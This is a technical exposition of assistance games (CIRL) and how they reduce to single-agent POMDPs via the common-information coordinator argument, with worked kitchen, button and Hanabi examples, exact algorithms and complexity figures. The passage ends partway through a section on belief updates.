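# Solving Assistance Games as POMDPs: The Reduction, Exact Algorithms and Their Limits

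## Assistance games, beliefs and what counts as a solution

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot who work towards one goal that only the human knows. "Robot" covers any AI assistant, with or without a body. The model comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. People are bad at writing down everything they want in a form that a machine can optimise, so the robot in an assistance game starts out uncertain about the goal and learns from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work uses, along with its other common name, CIRL. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a machine watches a person and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. CIRL is "cooperative" because the machine also acts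 and both players collect the same reward.

Deciding how the two players should act is a planning problem. The usual approach is to recast the game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem for a single agent who cannot observe the full state. Exact algorithms for POMDPs predate assistance games by decades, so a successful translation makes many existing methods available.

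### A cooking task

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen example to illustrate the problem. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat, no tomatoes) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every time step, each player prepares one unit of any ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wanted, and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which dish that is, and the human cannot tell it. Malik and colleagues impose this restriction to represent the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

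In the version of the task tested on human participants, the human and robot had only two steps. Together they could prepare at most four units of food, two of them by the human. Soup takes four moves and a sandwich takes three, so the human cannot finish either dish alone, and if the robot waits until it is sure of the recipe, it will be too late to make soup. The larger versions have *m* recipes and *n* ingredients, which gives each player *n* + 1 actions.

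### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a list of components:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | world states, visible to both players | how much of each ingredient is ready |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | actions of the human and of the robot | prepare one unit of something, or nothing |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | probability of the next world state | the chosen units join the pile |
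| $\Theta$ | possible reward parameters $\theta$; only the human observes the true one | the recipes |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the shared reward | 1 for the right dish, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | prior over the first world state and $\theta$ | empty kitchen, recipes equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much less a later reward counts |

Play begins with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step the players see the world state, act, and see each other's action. A policy specifies how a player acts after any history of states and actions; the human's policy can also depend on $\theta$. The robot's history does not include rewards, because the robot could often infer $\theta$ directly from them.

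Papers differ on who moves first. In the definition above, both players choose at the same time, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) keeps that rule for a house-building game in Minecraft. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before choosing her own, because people can usually predict a movement once it has begun. Participants in Malik and colleagues' kitchen task also watched the robot go first. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first and the robot responds within the same step.

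An optimal team does equally well whether both players act simultaneously or the robot acts first. A human who knows the robot's policy and has seen the same history can work out the robot's next action, so seeing it first tells her nothing new. Letting the human act first changes this, because the robot cannot predict an action that depends on a recipe it does not know. Seeing that action lets the robot use the clue in the same step instead of the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fit turn-taking into the simultaneous definition by having the game ignore the action of whichever player is off turn.

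### Hidden states and beliefs

Suppose for now that the human picks her actions by a known rule that depends only on her recipe and what is in the kitchen. The robot then faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the human is part of the environment.

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought much of this theory from operations research into AI, defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current one and the action. A robot that knew the recipe would face an MDP.

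A POMDP adds observations. The agent no longer sees the state; it receives a signal whose probability depends on its action and on the state that results. In the kitchen the hidden part of the state is the recipe and the signal is the human's action. What the agent can keep is a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

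$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum carries the old belief through the transition, the factor $O$ weights each state by how well it explains the observation, and the denominator makes the result add up to 1. In an assistance game both players see the world state and $\theta$ stays put, so the rule shrinks to

$$b'(\theta) \propto \Pr(a^H \mid s, a^R, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

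Take a human who, having seen the robot's move, picks at random among the kinds of ingredient her recipe still lacks, and does nothing once it lacks none. The robot starts with even odds and prepares meat. If she wants a sandwich she lacks only bread, so she prepares bread for certain. If she wants soup she lacks bread and tomatoes, and prepares bread half the time. When the robot sees bread, its belief in the sandwich rises from 1/2 to

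$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Had it seen tomatoes, the belief in soup would have jumped to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, nothing else in the history would help it get more reward. The agent can therefore discard the history and treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP. The drawback is that this MDP has a continuum of states, since probabilities vary continuously.

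The figure of 2/3 also depends on the rule the robot attributes to the human. If the robot had assumed that a human who wants soup always starts with tomatoes, it would have been certain she wanted the sandwich as soon as she picked bread. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the belief update in an assistance game depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with a different goal.

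### Conditional plans and alpha-vectors

An agent that will learn more as it acts needs a plan with branches. A conditional plan $\sigma = (a, v)$ consists of an action $a$ to take now and a map $v$ from each possible observation to a further plan. (Kaelbling and colleagues call it a policy tree.) In the kitchen, one such plan is to prepare meat, see what the human makes next, and then make bread if she made bread or tomatoes if she made tomatoes.

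How much a plan is worth depends on the hidden state. The list of its values, one for each state, is its alpha-vector. In the notation of Malik and colleagues, with $x$ for a state and $z$ for an observation,

$$\alpha_\sigma(x) = R(x) + \gamma \sum_{x'} \sum_{z} P(x', z \mid x, a)\; \alpha_{v(z)}(x').$$

That is the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over what might happen and what the agent might see, of the value of the plan it would then follow. The agent does not know $x$, so it averages again using its belief:

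$$V_\sigma(b) = \sum_x b(x)\,\alpha_\sigma(x).$$

The table below compares four of the robot's plans for the two-step kitchen with the random-picking human just described, without discounting. Each plan's full alpha-vector has an entry for every combination of recipe and kitchen contents, but the table gives only the two entries for an empty kitchen.

| Robot's plan | If sandwich | If soup | At even belief |
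|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meat, then bread if she made bread, tomatoes if she made tomatoes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B. Bread, then meat if she made bread, tomatoes if she made anything else | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C. Meat, then tomatoes whatever she did | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D. Nothing, then an ingredient the sandwich still lacks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

No belief makes plan C a better choice than B, or D a better choice than A, so a planner can delete C and D. The choice between A and B depends on the robot's belief. A robot that gives the sandwich a probability of 0.7 expects 0.85 from A and 0.65 from B.

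Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The value of acting optimally is the height of the highest line at each belief, so it is always convex. Here it is 1 when the robot is certain of either recipe and falls to 0.75 in the middle, where the robot has to guess.

### Value iteration

The standard exact algorithm builds these plans backwards from the last step. With one step left, a plan is a single action. With two steps left, the algorithm forms every plan that takes a first action and then, for each possible observation, follows one of the one-step plans it kept. It computes the alpha-vectors of the new plans from those of the old ones, prunes every plan that isn't best at any belief, and moves back another step. At the start of the game, it picks the plan with the highest value at the initial belief.

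Comparing plans in pairs doesn't find every plan that can be pruned. For example, suppose a fifth plan is worth 0.7 under either recipe. Neither A nor B beats it everywhere, since each is worth only 0.5 under one of the recipes. But at every belief, at least one of them is worth 0.75 or more, so the algorithm can discard the fifth plan. It detects such cases by solving a small linear program for each plan.

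The expense lies in the number of candidates. If $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|Z|$ the number of possible observations and $|\Gamma|$ the number of plans kept from the previous round, one step of value iteration generates

$$|A| \cdot |\Gamma|^{|Z|}$$

new plans. With three ingredients the robot has four actions and can observe four human actions. Without pruning, the four one-step plans become 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans, and those become about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. Most are useless, and later exact methods try to avoid generating them in the first place. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues searches directly for beliefs at which its current set of plans falls short, and adds a plan only when it finds one. For games without a fixed end the edge may have infinitely many segments, but a long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as desired.

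POMDPs do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1. Listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. With one step left, the agent listens unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. If it has no idea, opening a door is worth −45 on average, compared with −1 for listening. With two steps left, it always listens first, whatever it believes. It has no separate reward for gathering information and listens because plans that begin with listening have higher values.

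### Why the game is a team problem

So far the human has followed a known rule. In an assistance game she is a player who knows that the robot is watching, and she may choose an ingredient partly for what it will reveal. Her best action then depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Malik and colleagues observe that if we treat such a human as part of the environment, the environment's dynamics change whenever the robot's plan does, which a POMDP does not allow.

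The decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, does fit. It models sequential decisions by a team whose members have different information. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, joint actions, joint observations, transition and observation probabilities, and one reward function for the whole team. Each agent acts on its own observations and cannot explicitly share them. An assistance game meets this definition once its hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, which adds the reward parameter $\theta$ to the state $s$. The human observes both parts, the robot observes only $s$, each sees the other's actions, and they share $R$.

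In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) start by defining the game as a two-player Dec-POMDP in which each player also has only a partial view of the world. In the standard game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns once, at the beginning. This makes the standard game an unusually simple Dec-POMDP and lets an imaginary coordinator reduce the team's problem to a problem for one planner.

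### Three meanings of "solving"

Researchers say they have solved an assistance game when they have done any of three rather different things.

One is to compute an optimal policy pair, the two policies that together maximise the expected discounted reward

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. They add that finding it is "not the same as 'solving'" the game, because a robot in the real world must also cope with a partner who may not follow the plan. Later authors have mostly dropped this caveat. Malik and colleagues, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, simply call the optimal pair the solution.

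Another task is to fix the human's policy and compute the robot's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues use "solving" in this sense for their Minecraft game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They build a model of how people play and then search for an assistant that does well alongside it. With the human's policy fixed, the robot's problem is a true POMDP, called an assistance POMDP, and the techniques above apply directly. Any errors in the model of the human carry over into the solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that when a robot responds optimally to a human who acts as though she were alone, the human may do better by changing her behaviour. If she does, the robot's policy is a best response to behaviour she has abandoned.

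The remaining problem is getting two independent players to choose compatible policies. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which a human presses a blue or a red button, and the robot then picks up a blue or a red object. The buttons can mean their own colors or the opposite colors, and either code is optimal if both players use it. If the players use different codes, the robot picks up the wrong object every time, even though each player's policy is part of an optimal pair.

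In the button example, the players can also get stuck with a pair of policies that is worse than either code. Suppose the two objects are equally likely to be wanted, the human always presses blue, and the robot always fetches the red object. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing policy alone. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses the standard term for such a pair, person-by-person optimal, which means that it is a Nash equilibrium of the team's game. Every optimal pair has this property, but so do many poor ones.

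*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates a computational challenge from a coordination challenge. It studies a game of repeated rounds in which the human acts, the assistant responds, and the human's preference may change between rounds. With $N$ possible preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, a single round has $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ policy pairs, or 4,096 for two recipes and four actions per player. The computational challenge is to search this set. The coordination challenge arises when no central planner issues the policies, so each player must learn its own policy from what it sees. The human sees her preference, while the assistant sees only her action and the reward that follows, which the robot in the standard game does not see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the coordination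 challenge to future work, and conceded that programming both players to follow one agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

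## How shared information turns a team problem into one planner's problem

Even if one designer programs every player in advance, which sets the coordination challenge aside, the designer still has to find the best policies, and single-agent belief tracking does not carry over directly. Teammates see different things, so they hold different beliefs about the world. The reward also depends on what a player's teammates do, and they act on information that player lacks. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) point out in *Decentralized stochastic control* that a player's expected future reward depends on the whole team's strategies, past and future. A player therefore cannot work backwards from the last step, choosing one action at a time, as value iteration does.

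In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) avoid this problem by starting from common information, which is what every player knows and knows that the others know. Players who reason only from common information all reach the same belief.

### From 256 strategies to 32

Their opening example has two players who each act once. Both see a shared bit $Y^*$, and each also sees a private bit, $Y^1$ or $Y^2$. Each then chooses one of two actions, and the team's result depends on both actions and on a hidden bit $X$. A strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of shared and private bit, so each player has $2^4 = 16$ strategies, and a brute-force search has to evaluate $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs.

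We can now add an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared bit. Because good actions depend on the private bits, the coordinator picks a prescription for each player, which is a function from private information to actions. (AI researchers usually call this a decision rule.) Only four functions turn one bit into one of two actions: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the bit, or reverse it. That makes 16 pairs of prescriptions. The coordinator finds the best pair separately for $Y^* = 0$ and $Y^* = 1$, which takes 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations.

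The coordinator loses nothing by splitting the search, because the team's expected result is a sum of two parts:

$$\Pr(Y^*=0)\;\mathbb{E}[\,\text{result} \mid Y^*=0\,] + \Pr(Y^*=1)\;\mathbb{E}[\,\text{result} \mid Y^*=1\,].$$

The prescriptions for $Y^* = 0$ affect only the left part, and those for $Y^* = 1$ affect only the right, so the coordinator can optimize each part separately. It checks $16 + 16 = 32$ options, while brute force checks every combination of the two, or $16 \times 16 = 256$. If the shared observation had ten possible values, the coordinator would check $10 \times 16 = 160$ options and brute force would check $16^{10}$ strategy pairs, about 1.1 trillion.

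### The same idea over time

In the full model the players act repeatedly and share part of what they know as they go. Each time step runs as follows:

1. Each player $i$ makes a private observation $Y^i_t$ of the world state $X_t$.
2. Each player acts, using that observation, a local memory $M^i_t$ of its own past observations and actions, and a shared memory $C_t$ that everyone can read.
3. Each player copies part of its private data into the shared memory. $Z_t$ stands for everything the team adds at this step.
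4. Each player keeps some or all of the rest in its local memory.

A protocol fixed in advance determines what the players share. They might share everything after a delay of a few steps, or share their actions but never their observations.

The coordinator reads the shared memory and issues new prescriptions at every step. Nayyar and colleagues prove that its problem is a POMDP:

| Part of a POMDP | In the coordinator's problem |
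|---|---|
| hidden state | the world state, plus every player's private observation and local memory |
| action | one prescription for each player |
| observation | the newly shared data $Z_t$ |
| belief $\pi_t$ | probabilities of the hidden states, given the shared memory and past prescriptions |

Write $s$ for a hidden state, $\gamma$ for the prescriptions and $h(s, \gamma)$ for the data the players would share if the hidden state were $s$. After seeing shared data $z$, the coordinator updates its belief by

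$$\pi_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, \gamma)\;\mathbb{1}[h(s,\gamma) = z]\;\pi_t(s)}{\sum_s \mathbb{1}[h(s,\gamma) = z]\;\pi_t(s)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so it removes every hidden state in which the players would have shared something else. The rest works as in any POMDP.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) illustrates the update with a small card game. Two players each hold one of two cards, which only the holder sees. Player 1 takes one of three actions, then player 2 sees that action and takes one of three actions. As in an assistance game, the update depends on the whole rule that assigns an action to each card. Seeing player 1 take action A reveals the card if the coordinator prescribed A for one card and B for the other, but reveals nothing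 if it prescribed A for both.

The game also shows how much work the coordinator saves. Player 1 has $3^2 = 9$ strategies. Player 2 can face six combinations of its own card and the action it observes, so it has $3^6 = 729$ strategies, which makes 6,561 pairs of strategies. The coordinator considers nine prescriptions for player 1. Three of them lead to one possible action and six lead to two, which gives 15 situations. In each situation the coordinator chooses among nine prescriptions for player 2, so it makes 135 evaluations in total.

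For longer games the coordinator works backwards with a dynamic program. Nayyar and colleagues minimise a cost; with a reward $r$ to maximise instead, each step solves

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma^1, \dots, \gamma^n} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(X_t, U_t) + V_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; \pi, \gamma \,\right],$$

where $U_t$ stands for the actions that the prescriptions produce. The value function is piecewise linear in the belief, as in any POMDP, so algorithms based on alpha-vectors apply.

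### Why no coordinator has to be present

The coordinator is useful only if its best result equals the best the team could do without it. Nayyar and colleagues show that the two are equal by translating team strategies into coordinator strategies and vice versa.

The coordinator can reproduce any team strategy. At each step, it reads the shared memory, fills that part into each player's strategy, and gives the player the resulting function, which depends only on private data. Suppose the original team and the coordinated team face the same chance events. The players make the same observations at step one, so they take the same actions, and the next world state, local memories and shared data are also the same. The same reasoning applies to each later step. Since the two teams behave identically for every set of chance events, they have the same expected reward.

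Conversely, the players can carry out a coordinator's strategy without receiving any messages from the coordinator, as long as they agree on the strategy before play. The shared memory never loses anything, so each player can replay it from the start and work out each set of prescriptions in turn, up to the present. The player then applies its own current prescription to its private data.

Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn this into a planning method. During play, each player independently solves the coordinator's problem by building a search tree from random simulations. The players use a common random number generator, so they all build the same tree and reach the same prescriptions without exchanging messages.

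The equivalence also shows that some optimal strategy uses only each player's private data and the common belief $\pi_t$, so players can ignore the rest of the shared history. This requires that the shared memory never lose old data, because otherwise the belief update would fail. It also requires that players cannot copy shared data into their local memories, because the hidden state would then have to include the whole shared history and would grow at every step.

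### Two older approaches

Control theorists already had two general methods for such problems. The person-by-person approach fixes every player's strategy except one, computes that player's best response, and repeats this for each player in turn until no one can improve the result by changing only their own strategy. In the example with 256 strategy pairs, computing each best response takes only 16 evaluations. But the process can stop at a poor pair of strategies, such as the human always pressing blue and the robot always fetching red.

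The approach can also narrow the search for a team strategy. If a player always has a best response with some property, whatever the others do, then some best team strategy has that property too, and the search can skip strategies without it. But this argument cannot show that the common belief is enough. If one player's strategy uses the entire shared history, a teammate may need the entire history to predict that player. The players can replace the shared history with the common belief only if they all do so together, and proving that this doesn't hurt the team's performance requires the coordinator's viewpoint.

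An imaginary designer can find the best team strategy by choosing everyone's complete control laws before play, with no feedback during it. Those laws must cover everything the shared memory could contain, whereas the coordinator knows what it actually contains and chooses only for that. The difference is largest when the players have no private information. If they all see the same binary signal at each step, a control law for step ten needs an entry for each of the 1,024 possible signal sequences. The coordinator has seen which sequence occurred and only has to pick an action for each player, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP.

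Best responses remain in use because exact methods require so much computation. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* rejects the designer's approach for all but small problems because its dynamic program is exponentially large, and notes that some teams have no common information to exploit. The paper's own algorithm iterates best responses to find a local, not necessarily global, optimum.

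### Where the cost goes

The coordinator's actions are functions, and there are a great many functions. If player $i$ has $|U^i|$ actions and its private information can take $|M^i|$ values, the number of joint prescriptions at one step is

$$\prod_i |U^i|^{|M^i|}.$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a small example with three players, each with eight possible private observations and four actions. Each player has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ prescriptions, so the coordinator has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations to choose from at a single step.

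This gets worse as private memories grow. Suppose players share their actions but keep all their observations private. With binary observations, a player can have $2^t$ different private histories at step $t$, and with two actions it has $2^{2^t}$ prescriptions. That is 16 at step two, 65,536 at step four and about 4.3 billion at step five. Sharing observations after a fixed delay avoids the problem, because old observations move to the shared memory. An assistance game also avoids it, because the human's private information is one parameter that never changes.

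The belief is also a joint distribution over everyone's private information. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023) observes that single-agent POMDP algorithms can solve the coordinator's problem in principle, but that single-agent POMDPs are already hard to solve. The reduction allows known algorithms to be used, but it does not make the problem small.

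Some patterns of sharing lead to easier problems. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that also decide what to tell each other. It relies on cases where the common belief depends only on the shared data and not on the strategies that produced it. For several such problems, its algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Any game in which players signal through their actions fails this condition, including the card game above, where what action A reveals depends on the prescription behind it.

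### Public beliefs in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game built around such signals. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they can use a limited supply of hints to point out the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Foerster and colleagues trained a program for the two-player game on the coordinator's problem. They call the common belief a public belief. Their method was the first to apply the idea to a problem of this size.

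At the start of a game there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands, too many for the program to track the exact belief. It treats the cards as roughly independent and keeps separate probabilities for each. After each action it samples possible hands and keeps those with which the teammate would have acted that way. It also avoids listing prescriptions by using a neural network that gives action probabilities separately for each private observation. The size of the choice then grows linearly with the number of observations instead of exponentially. Both players draw from these probabilities with a random seed they shared beforehand, so both know the complete prescription.

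The program averaged 24.174 points and scored a perfect 25 in 58.6% of games. The best hand-written program that Foerster and colleagues found, FireFlower, averaged 23.37. A neural network given beliefs based only on hints and card counts, not on why the teammate had chosen an action, averaged 23.919. That is about a quarter of a point less than the program, but the network played a perfect game only 47.5% of the time.

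The program also developed conventions, such as using a hint of "red" or "yellow" to tell the partner to play the newest card. The partner did so over 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information players had about their hands came from conventions rather than the literal content of hints. The program learned these conventions by playing with itself, and the researchers leave collaboration with human players to future work.

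### Occupancy states

When teammates share no information during play, the coordinator receives no observations, and its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has issued. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, call this belief an occupancy state. It gives the probability of every combination of world state and private histories under the policies followed so far.

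Once the planner chooses its next prescriptions, it can calculate the next occupancy state with certainty. A Dec-POMDP without communication therefore becomes an MDP with continuous states and deterministic transitions, which the planner can solve before play begins. Both Zhang and colleagues and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describe occupancy states as the special case of the common belief in which the common information is empty.

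Dibangoye and colleagues developed the method because the number of policies over full histories grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game. Occupancy states let the planner merge private histories that call for the same behaviour, and the value function is again piecewise linear and convex. But at each occupancy state, the planner still has to choose actions for every player and every history together.

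### Choosing for one player at a time

The planner can separate these choices when one player knows everything the other knows. Suppose all of the subordinate's information is public, and the superior sees it and also has one of eight possible private histories. Each player has four actions. The planner can give the subordinate a single action, but must give the superior a prescription with an action for each private history, so there are $4 \times 4^8 = 262{,}144$ joint choices.

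Suppose the policies for all later steps are fixed. For any one action by the subordinate, the expected reward is a sum over the superior's eight histories, and each term depends only on what the superior does in that history. The planner can therefore choose the best of four actions for each history separately, which takes 32 evaluations, or 128 across the subordinate's four actions. The search splits for the same reason as in the 256-to-32 example, but here it splits by the superior's private history.

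This calculation would not work if the subordinate also had private information. The superior's best action would then depend on what the subordinate did in each of several private situations, and the subordinate's choices would depend on the superior's in the same way. The calculation also requires fixed later policies. Otherwise, changing the superior's action in one history could change the subordinate's later beliefs, and therefore the value of all the other histories. Since the value function is a maximum of linear functions, each belonging to one set of later policies, the planner can repeat the calculation for every function it has kept and take the best result.

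Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, apply this to two players who are both unsure of the world state. They prove that the superior can act on an ordinary belief about the world, and that the subordinate can act on a distribution over the beliefs the superior might hold. If the players' observations together reveal the world state, the subordinate's distribution becomes an ordinary belief over states. Hadfield-Menell, Malik and their colleagues studied this case in assistance games.

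To test the separated choice, Xie and colleagues built it into heuristic search value iteration, a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the value and narrows the gap through repeated trial runs. They compared it with two versions that choose whole prescriptions, one by listing them all and the other by solving a mixed-integer program. The tests used six standard problems with ten steps and a five-hour limit. On a two-player form of the tiger problem, the new version completed about 652 trials per second, compared with 0.55 for the listing version and 0.005 for the mixed-integer version. On the large Mars problem, only the new version found an optimal solution.

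The fast version stores values for the policies it is currently improving and generalises less from one belief to another, so it often needs more trials, such as 83 instead of 50 on a recycling task. To save space, it keeps only the last few steps of the subordinate's history, which can make its bounds invalid. On the tiger problem, its lower bound exceeded its upper bound when it kept one, two or six steps. With seven steps, it found the optimal value in 2.3 seconds.

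*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a chain of command in which each player knows everything the players below know. One example is a convoy of self-driving vehicles in which each vehicle passes its data to the one behind. The planner starts with the best-informed player and finds its best action for every combination of histories and subordinates' actions. It then moves down the chain, choosing for each player given how those above will respond. From the bottom, it works back up and reads off each player's action.

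In this search, one such backup takes time proportional to the number of players, actions and situations, whereas joint choice takes doubly exponential time. But the number of situations can grow exponentially with the length of the game and the size of the team.

Peralez and colleagues tested the method in point-based value iteration, a planner that updates values only at selected beliefs. The games lasted 30 steps, and each run could take up to 30 minutes. The table gives the seconds per backup.

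| Problem | Players | One player at a time | Mixed-integer program | Listing all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 3 | 0.05 | 19.28 | 143.59 |
| Recycling | 4 | 0.19 | 835.96 | over the limit |
| Tiger | 3 | 1.05 | 141.72 | over the limit |
| 3×3 grid | 2 | 0.61 | 1,329.33 | over the limit |
| Broadcast channel | 10 | 139.82 | over the limit | over the limit |

Faster backups also led to better policies within the time limit. On the three-player tiger problem, the new method reached a value of 262.5, compared with 218.8 for the mixed-integer program. Peralez and colleagues also ran two learning methods that do not aim for a global optimum. On the six-player tiger problem, they scored 201 and −130, while the new method scored 484. The gap could vanish where players affected each other only weakly. On the four-player broadcast channel, one of the learning methods matched the new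 method's 24.94.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends sequential choice to teams without a chain of command. Its planner chooses the players' decision rules one at a time, taking earlier choices into account, and the paper proves that an optimal solution to this sequential problem is also optimal for the original one. But the planning horizon grows, because each step of the game becomes one planning step per player.

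## The reduction applied to assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the coordinator argument to assistance games, where the human's reward parameter θ is the only private information. They proved in Theorem 1 that every assistance game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. In this POMDP, one planner can earn the same expected discounted reward as any human-robot policy pair in the original game.

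Because θ never changes, the number of hidden states doesn't grow during play. The two-step kitchen can hold 35 combinations of up to four prepared units, and there are two recipes, so the coordinator has 70 hidden states.

### The coordinator POMDP

Assistance games fit a special case that Nayyar and colleagues had already worked through. In that case all players see a global state, each player also has a local state that only it sees, and everyone's actions become public. In an assistance game the global state is the world state, the human's local state is θ, and the robot has no local state at all. The full specification is:

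| Part of the POMDP | In an assistance game |
|---|---|
| hidden state | the pair $(s, \theta)$ |
| first state | a draw from $P_0$ |
| action | a pair $(\delta, a^R)$: a decision rule $\delta: \Theta \to A^H$ for the human and an action for the robot |
| transition | $s'$ comes from $T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)$, and $\theta$ stays the same |
| observation | the human's action $a^H = \delta(\theta)$ and the new world state $s'$ |
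| reward | $R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta)$, which the coordinator does not observe |
| discount | $\gamma$, as in the game |

Only the human needs a decision rule, because the robot has no private information for a rule to depend on. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, one coordinator action is for the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread. With two possible recipes and four actions per player, the human has 4² = 16 decision rules. Pairing each rule with one of the robot's four actions gives 64 coordinator actions.

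### Proof of the theorem

The public history $h_t$ consists of all world states up to step $t$ and all past actions of both players. The proof uses the two-way translation from the general coordinator argument.

1. **From a pair to a coordinator.** Take any policy pair $(\pi^H, \pi^R)$. After history $h_t$, let the coordinator choose the robot action $\pi^R(h_t)$ and the decision rule $\delta_t(\theta) = \pi^H(h_t, \theta)$. The coordinator can write this rule down without knowing θ, because it only has to work out what the human's policy would do for each possible value.
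2. **The same play follows.** Given the same $s_0$, θ and chance events, both versions produce the same actions, world states and rewards at every step, so their expected discounted rewards are equal.
3. **From a coordinator to a pair.** Now take any coordinator policy. Both players know it and both see $h_t$, so each can work out the current pair $(\delta_t, a^R_t)$. The human applies $\delta_t$ to her θ and the robot carries out $a^R_t$. By the argument of step 2, they earn what the coordinator would have earned.

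The best coordinator policy therefore has the same value as the best policy pair. Allowing randomised policies does not raise this value, because a randomised pair's value is an average of the values of deterministic pairs, and at least one of those pairs does at least as well as the average.

The theorem's wording covers only the first direction, which guarantees that the coordinator does at least as well as the players. Without step 3, the POMDP might have a better optimum than any real pair could reach. The original proof addresses this in one sentence, with the claim that the robot "can also simulate" the coordinator. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews, and one reviewer objected to this sentence, calling the proof either wrong or unclear. The reviewer argued that the robot could not simulate the coordinator because the coordinator's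 actions include a decision rule for the human.

The theorem still holds, because the objection concerns only its wording. The robot computes the whole pair but carries out only its own half. It still has to know the human's decision rule, because it cannot interpret the human's next action without it.

Another reviewer found it strange that both players know the prior $P_0$, given that the human knows θ, and suggested reading $P_0$ as the robot's initial belief. The proof works under that reading as long as the human knows that belief. The coordinator's policy depends on the prior, so a human who assumed the wrong prior would work out the wrong decision rules.

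### What an action reveals

Suppose the coordinator issues $(\delta, a^R)$ and then sees the human take action $a^H$. Once both actions are known, the next world state carries no further information about θ, and the belief update becomes

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta') = a^H]\; b(\theta')}.$$

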